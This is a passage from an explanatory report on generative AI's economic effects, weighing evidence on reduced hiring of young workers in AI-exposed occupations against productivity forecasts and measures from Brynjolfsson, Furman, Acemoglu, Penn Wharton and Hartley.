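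It is harder to tell whether AI caused the shortfall. Occupations that employ many graduates tend to be more exposed to AI, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 points to 9. They argue that this adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at what people learn from textbooks. Exposed occupations also boomed in the pandemic. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, and 13 of those points only reversed the boom. The other 17 took it below its 2018 and 2019 level, and it kept falling after interest rates had peaked, which the end of the pandemic boom alone would not explain.

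The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was not distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also say in *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revision, that their estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices once they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring. They present the findings as descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

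Other researchers have found mixed support:

- Anthropic finds that people aged 22 to 25 have become 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that is barely significant. It finds no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers.
- Ahn and Carollo find that exposed workers of all ages have had more trouble finding jobs since language models arrived, while their risk of losing one has hardly changed relative to other workers. They also see recent signs of recovery.
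- Liberty Street Economics reports that, within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior posts have moved in parallel.
- Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, testimony to a Senate committee, cites Ryan Nunn of Yale's Budget Lab, who found no strong evidence of an effect in the government's monthly employment data. He also cites the economist Jed Kolko's warning that exposure scores may pick up other differences between occupations, such as remote work or pandemic over-hiring.

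The most recent evidence comes from unemployment claims. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through October 2026. Claims from exposed workers with college degrees rose after ChatGPT's release and were still high in May, as were claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology. So layoffs may have begun in some places without showing up in national averages. The tracker covers few new graduates, because they often haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits.

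### What the missing hires could add to productivity

The ADP figures give a rough upper limit on the productivity growth that could have come from hiring fewer young people. The two most exposed groups of occupations employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, and their employment has since fallen 21 points behind that of the less exposed groups. That amounts to 12% of the age group's jobs, or at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. If firms had produced just as much without these workers, output per worker would be about 1.2% higher after three and a half years, or about a third of a percentage point a year.

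The true figure is probably well below that. New graduates produce less than the average worker, ADP's clients employ an unusually large share of people in exposed occupations, and the government survey shows a much smaller gap.

Rinehart suggests that AI has made hiring work less well because applicants can send out hundreds of tailored applications, employers post openings they are in no hurry to fill, and beginners have no track record to set them apart. If he is right, AI has kept some young people out of work without making the firms that turned them down more productive.

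## Growth forecasts: Brynjolfsson, Acemoglu and Hartley's figures

Hiring fewer graduates could have added at most a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study behind that figure, expects AI to add much more and thinks the gains have begun to show in the national statistics. Daron Acemoglu forecasts a gain too small to detect in those statistics. His forecast assumes that AI saves far less on each task than the workers in Hartley's survey report.

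### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why a valuable technology might look like a failure at first. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain people, reorganize work and put its data in order. This work is an investment that pays off for years, but the national accounts count the hours spent on it while leaving most of its value out of output. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high once the new methods pay off.

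Suppose a firm's 100 employees make $20 million of goods a year, and four of them spend a year working out how to use AI. The other 96 make $19.2 million, so measured productivity falls by 4%. The next year the four return to their usual work, and the new methods raise the firm's output to $21.2 million. Measured productivity rises by more than 10%, although the new methods are only 6% better than the old ones.

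The hidden investment can be large. When Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected for the part tied to computer hardware and software, their estimate of total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official measure at the end of 2017.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, sees something similar happening with AI. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI Really Raised Productivity?"), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his view that some firms are less productive for now because they hired many people to explore AI and haven't mastered it. Most firms have yet to use AI on any scale, but perhaps 10% have worked out how to do so, and their gains are large.

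The J-curve is weak evidence because it fits almost any set of figures. Weak productivity growth can mean that firms are still investing, and strong growth can mean that the investment is starting to raise output. Economists would need a separate measure of the hidden investment to test the idea.

### The bet with Robert Gordon

Before ChatGPT came out, Brynjolfsson bet Robert Gordon that American productivity growth would average over 1.8% a year in the 2020s. Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, is known for doubting that digital technology can match the great inventions of the past. The bet uses the standard official measure, output per hour in nonfarm businesses.

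Brynjolfsson is winning his bet. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), a report on the official release, puts growth at 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year in the 2007–2019 business cycle. Productivity has therefore risen by nearly 16% in total. An average of 1.8% a year over ten years requires a total rise of 19.5%, so he will win if productivity grows by about 1% a year for the rest of the decade.

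The bet says little about AI, however, since it covers growth from any cause and nearly three of its ten years had passed when ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson made the case for AI itself in the Financial Times in February 2026. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice its average over the previous decade. Revised statistics had shown far fewer new jobs than first reported, while output had held up. He suggested that the economy was passing from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase", but added that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a new trend. (The Economist's estimate for 2025, published the same month, was about 1.9%.)

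Productivity figures since then have been good but show no acceleration. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but single quarters are unreliable. The release that reported this figure also revised second-quarter growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity grew 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That was no faster than its average since 2019, although more Americans used AI at work that year than ever before.

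Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI's spread. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects. Furman told Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, a small part of the 16%, but he is also optimistic and expects productivity growth to settle at around 2.5% a year.

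### Slow hiring and the business cycle

Output per hour can rise quickly when output grows quickly or when hours worked grow slowly. In the third quarter of 2026, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% and hours worked at 0.1%. Matthew Martin of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics told Marketplace that the labor force was growing slowly, which had slowed growth in total hours (*What continued productivity growth might say about this economy*, 2026).

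Slower growth in hours can raise productivity without any new technology. If hours grow one percentage point more slowly while firms add equipment at the same pace, capital per hour grows one point faster, which adds about a third of a point to growth in output per hour. Weak hiring can also raise average productivity by keeping out beginners, who produce less than experienced staff.

Brynjolfsson reads the same weak hiring and solid output as a sign that firms need fewer people because of AI. Total factor productivity helps distinguish the two explanations, because it should rise if AI is making firms more efficient but need not rise if they simply have more equipment per hour of work.

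Total factor productivity has barely grown. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. On that measure, total factor productivity grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew by roughly 2.5%. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that by his own calculations, total factor productivity contributed nothing to labor productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and that it fell on the 2026 data.

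One year of this measure is too little to support a conclusion, since economists calculate it as a residual, which includes any errors in the other figures. A proponent of the J-curve could also argue that unmeasured investment is holding it down, but that would mean the economy is still in the dip and has not yet reached the harvest phase. On present evidence, slow growth in hours and heavy investment explain the recent strength of labor productivity better than AI's effect on the people who use it.

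### GDP from building data centers

AI has also raised GDP through the construction of data centers. This construction counts toward GDP right away, even if the buildings later stand empty and AI makes no one more productive.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate how much the building boom added to GDP. He compares what happened with a simulated economy in which spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, actual spending exceeded that trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra spending went to imports, which add nothing to American GDP because the accounts add an imported chip as investment and subtract it as an import. The building boom therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

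The stock market boom that accompanied the building boom mattered more, because people spend more when their portfolios grow. Together the two booms raised GDP by about 0.6%, compared with about 0.1% for the building boom alone, and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Both GDP figures describe a level reached after a little over two years, so they amount to less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. In the model, losing both booms would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

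An earlier, much more dramatic estimate from Furman is still cited. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, reports Furman's calculation that the economy would hardly have grown in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centers and information processing technology. That calculation subtracted the investment from GDP growth. The 2026 estimate also accounts for the imports that came with the investment and for interest rates, which rose with the extra demand and held back housing. It is therefore a better measure of what the boom has added.

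None of this includes any productivity gain from using AI. Furman thinks such gains are starting to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### Acemoglu's formula

National statistics combine AI with everything else that happens to the economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, avoids the problem by starting with individual tasks and adding them up. The paper first circulated in April 2024, and its method rests on a result called Hulten's theorem. If a set of tasks accounts for 5% of GDP and AI makes them 20% cheaper, the economy can produce what it did before with 1% fewer resources, which is a 1% rise in total factor productivity. In general:

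gain in TFP = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

= 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years

This is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu expects GDP to rise somewhat more, by around 1% over the decade, because firms would also invest more.

Acemoglu calculates each of the two inputs by multiplying two estimates. He takes about 20% of the economy's tasks to be exposed to AI and assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. To estimate the saving in labor costs, he averages the 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment with the 14% from a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which an AI assistant made customer service agents more productive, and gets 27%. Labor makes up a little over half the cost of the exposed tasks, so a 27% saving on labor reduces their total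 cost by 14.4%.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. Writing and customer service are easy for AI to learn because there is a clear standard of success. Many other tasks depend on context and have no agreed measure of a good result. When he assumed smaller savings on those tasks, the first draft's estimate fell from 0.71% to less than 0.55%.

Acemoglu's forecast was 0.71% over a decade, which is easy to misread as an annual figure, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) pointed out when the draft appeared. The blog post describes ten times as much growth, 0.71 percentage points a year, as plausible.

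*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu's estimate leaves out the most important channels, above all research, where wider use of deep learning could double the rate of productivity growth. The objection is right about the formula, which adds up savings on existing tasks and so cannot include inventions. How much the omission matters within ten years is less clear. Jones and Tonetti do include automated research in their model, and their output gain by 2040 is 4%, which is several times Acemoglu's figure but still small in any one year.

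The 23% figure is the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm typically has to pay for a system built for its own task, while an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser. Costs are also falling fast. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make AI models three times more efficient each year, so a task that wasn't worth giving to AI in 2024 may be worth it now.

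Acemoglu's forecast of AI's reach already looks too low. According to Bick and his co-authors, Americans were using AI in 6.3% of their work hours by the second quarter of 2026, more than the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade. The two measures aren't identical, since people can use AI on a task without saving money.

### The Penn Wharton projection

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, published its own estimate in September 2025, in Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*. The estimate uses Acemoglu's formula and the same 23%, but puts the share of exposed work at 40%, double his figure.

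Most of the difference comes from one category of task. The researchers who produced the exposure ratings sorted tasks by how much of the work AI could do, and gave the category "50 to 90 percent" a score of 0.5. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half of such a task, and left the category out. Arnon used the original definition and counted these tasks at 70%. Arnon is more faithful to the ratings on this point, and the correction alone raises the forecast much of the way to double.

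Arnon also lets the saving on labor costs rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, and adds a third term to the formula for how quickly firms adopt AI. Arnon projects that in 2035 productivity and GDP will both be 1.5% higher than they would have been without AI. The gain grows to almost 3% in 2055 and 3.7% in 2075. The boost to annual growth is largest in 2032, at 0.2 percentage points, and later drops below 0.04. In this forecast, AI is like the light bulb discussed earlier, in that it raises the level of productivity but has little lasting effect on the growth rate.

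The early part of this path may be too slow. Arnon puts AI's contribution in 2025 at 0.01 percentage points. The Economist's range for about the same period was 0.25 to 0.5, though the magazine thought this too generous. Arnon's timetable draws on earlier technologies such as the personal computer, which 40% to 50% of workers were using ten years after launch. Generative AI reached 45% in under four years by Bick's count, although most people use it for only a small part of their work. The projection also leaves out new products, new tasks and any effect on innovation.

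### Hartley's time saving in the formula

The following calculation is an illustration based on Hartley's data, not a forecast he has made. Workers in his survey reported saving about two-thirds of their time on tasks done with AI, which is probably much too high. If labor is a little over half the cost of a task, a two-thirds saving in labor cuts the total cost by about 36%. With Acemoglu's task share of 4.6%, the ten-year gain is 4.6% × 36%, or about 1.6%.

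That is two and a half times Acemoglu's forecast, but still only 0.16 percentage points a year. Even if AI eliminated all the labor in the affected tasks, the gain would be about 2.5%, because 95% of the economy's work would be unchanged.

Hartley's survey also has data on the share of work that AI reaches, and this changes the result more. The share of American work hours spent with AI in the earlier illustration was, by coincidence, also 4.6%, but it counted hours after AI had shortened the tasks. Without AI, the same tasks would have taken three times as long and made up 12.7% of all work, which is the share the formula needs. The table applies the same conversion to the figures from Bick and his co-authors.

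| Inputs | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's ten-year forecast | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Acemoglu's task share, Hartley's time saving | 4.6% | 36% | 1.6% |
| Bick and colleagues, second quarter of 2026 | 8.3% | 14% | 1.1% |
| Hartley's hours and time saving, 2025 | 12.7% | 36% | 4.5% |

The last two rows describe gains that AI would already have produced if workers had turned all the saved time into output. The 4.5% is about half the earlier illustration's 9% because Acemoglu's formula counts savings on labor but not on equipment or buildings. The national figures are hard to reconcile with a 4.5% gain but not with a 1.1% gain, which would mean that AI has already passed Acemoglu's estimate for the decade. If workers keep half of the saved time for themselves, the 1.1% falls to a little under 0.6%, close to the half a point that Furman credits to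 AI.

Acemoglu's assumption that AI saves 27% per task has held up rather well, since Bick's respondents report saving about 26% of their time. The main disagreement is over how much of the economy's work AI will affect. To add 10% to productivity over a decade (roughly one percentage point a year), AI would have to affect about 70% of all tasks at Acemoglu's saving per task, or 28% at Hartley's.

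### New tasks, and Hartley's interviews

The formula also leaves out work that doesn't exist yet. Acemoglu has long argued that such work determines whether a technology benefits workers. Hartley has discussed the subject on his podcast with Acemoglu and with Simon Johnson, Acemoglu's colleague at MIT and co-author on the 2023 book *Power and Progress*.

In the Hoover Institution recording, Hartley asks Acemoglu how to make generative AI complement people rather than replace them, and whether policymakers should already be acting. Acemoglu cites early nineteenth-century British weavers, whose wages fell to almost a third of their former level when machines took over their work. Wages recovered later in the industrial revolution, when technology created new work for people and trade unions helped them bargain. He expects companies to use AI mainly for automation, partly because large technology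 firms make their money from automation tools and advertising, and partly because the industry is fixated on building humanlike machines. His remedies include a tax on digital advertising, which Hartley brought up, and a federal agency to support AI that helps workers. They don't discuss his growth estimate.

Hartley's earlier interview with Johnson, also for the Hoover Institution, contains no growth estimate either. Hartley asked about mass unemployment, a universal basic income and a tax on robots. Johnson did not expect mass unemployment and opposed a basic income, chiefly because people want to work. He thought the tax system favored machines over labor too much. His model for a good outcome was Henry Ford, who automated car production but created so many new tasks, including those of white-collar planners and engineers, that employment in the industry grew. Johnson worried that AI seemed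 to be arriving much faster than electricity, which factories took 30 or 40 years to adopt.

If AI creates new tasks as Ford's factories did, Acemoglu's formula will understate the gains. Hartley's survey can't show whether this is happening, because workers choose from a list of 35 familiar kinds of task. Humlum and Vestergaard found new tasks in Denmark, which suggests AI may be creating them, but these tasks have had no visible effect on pay.
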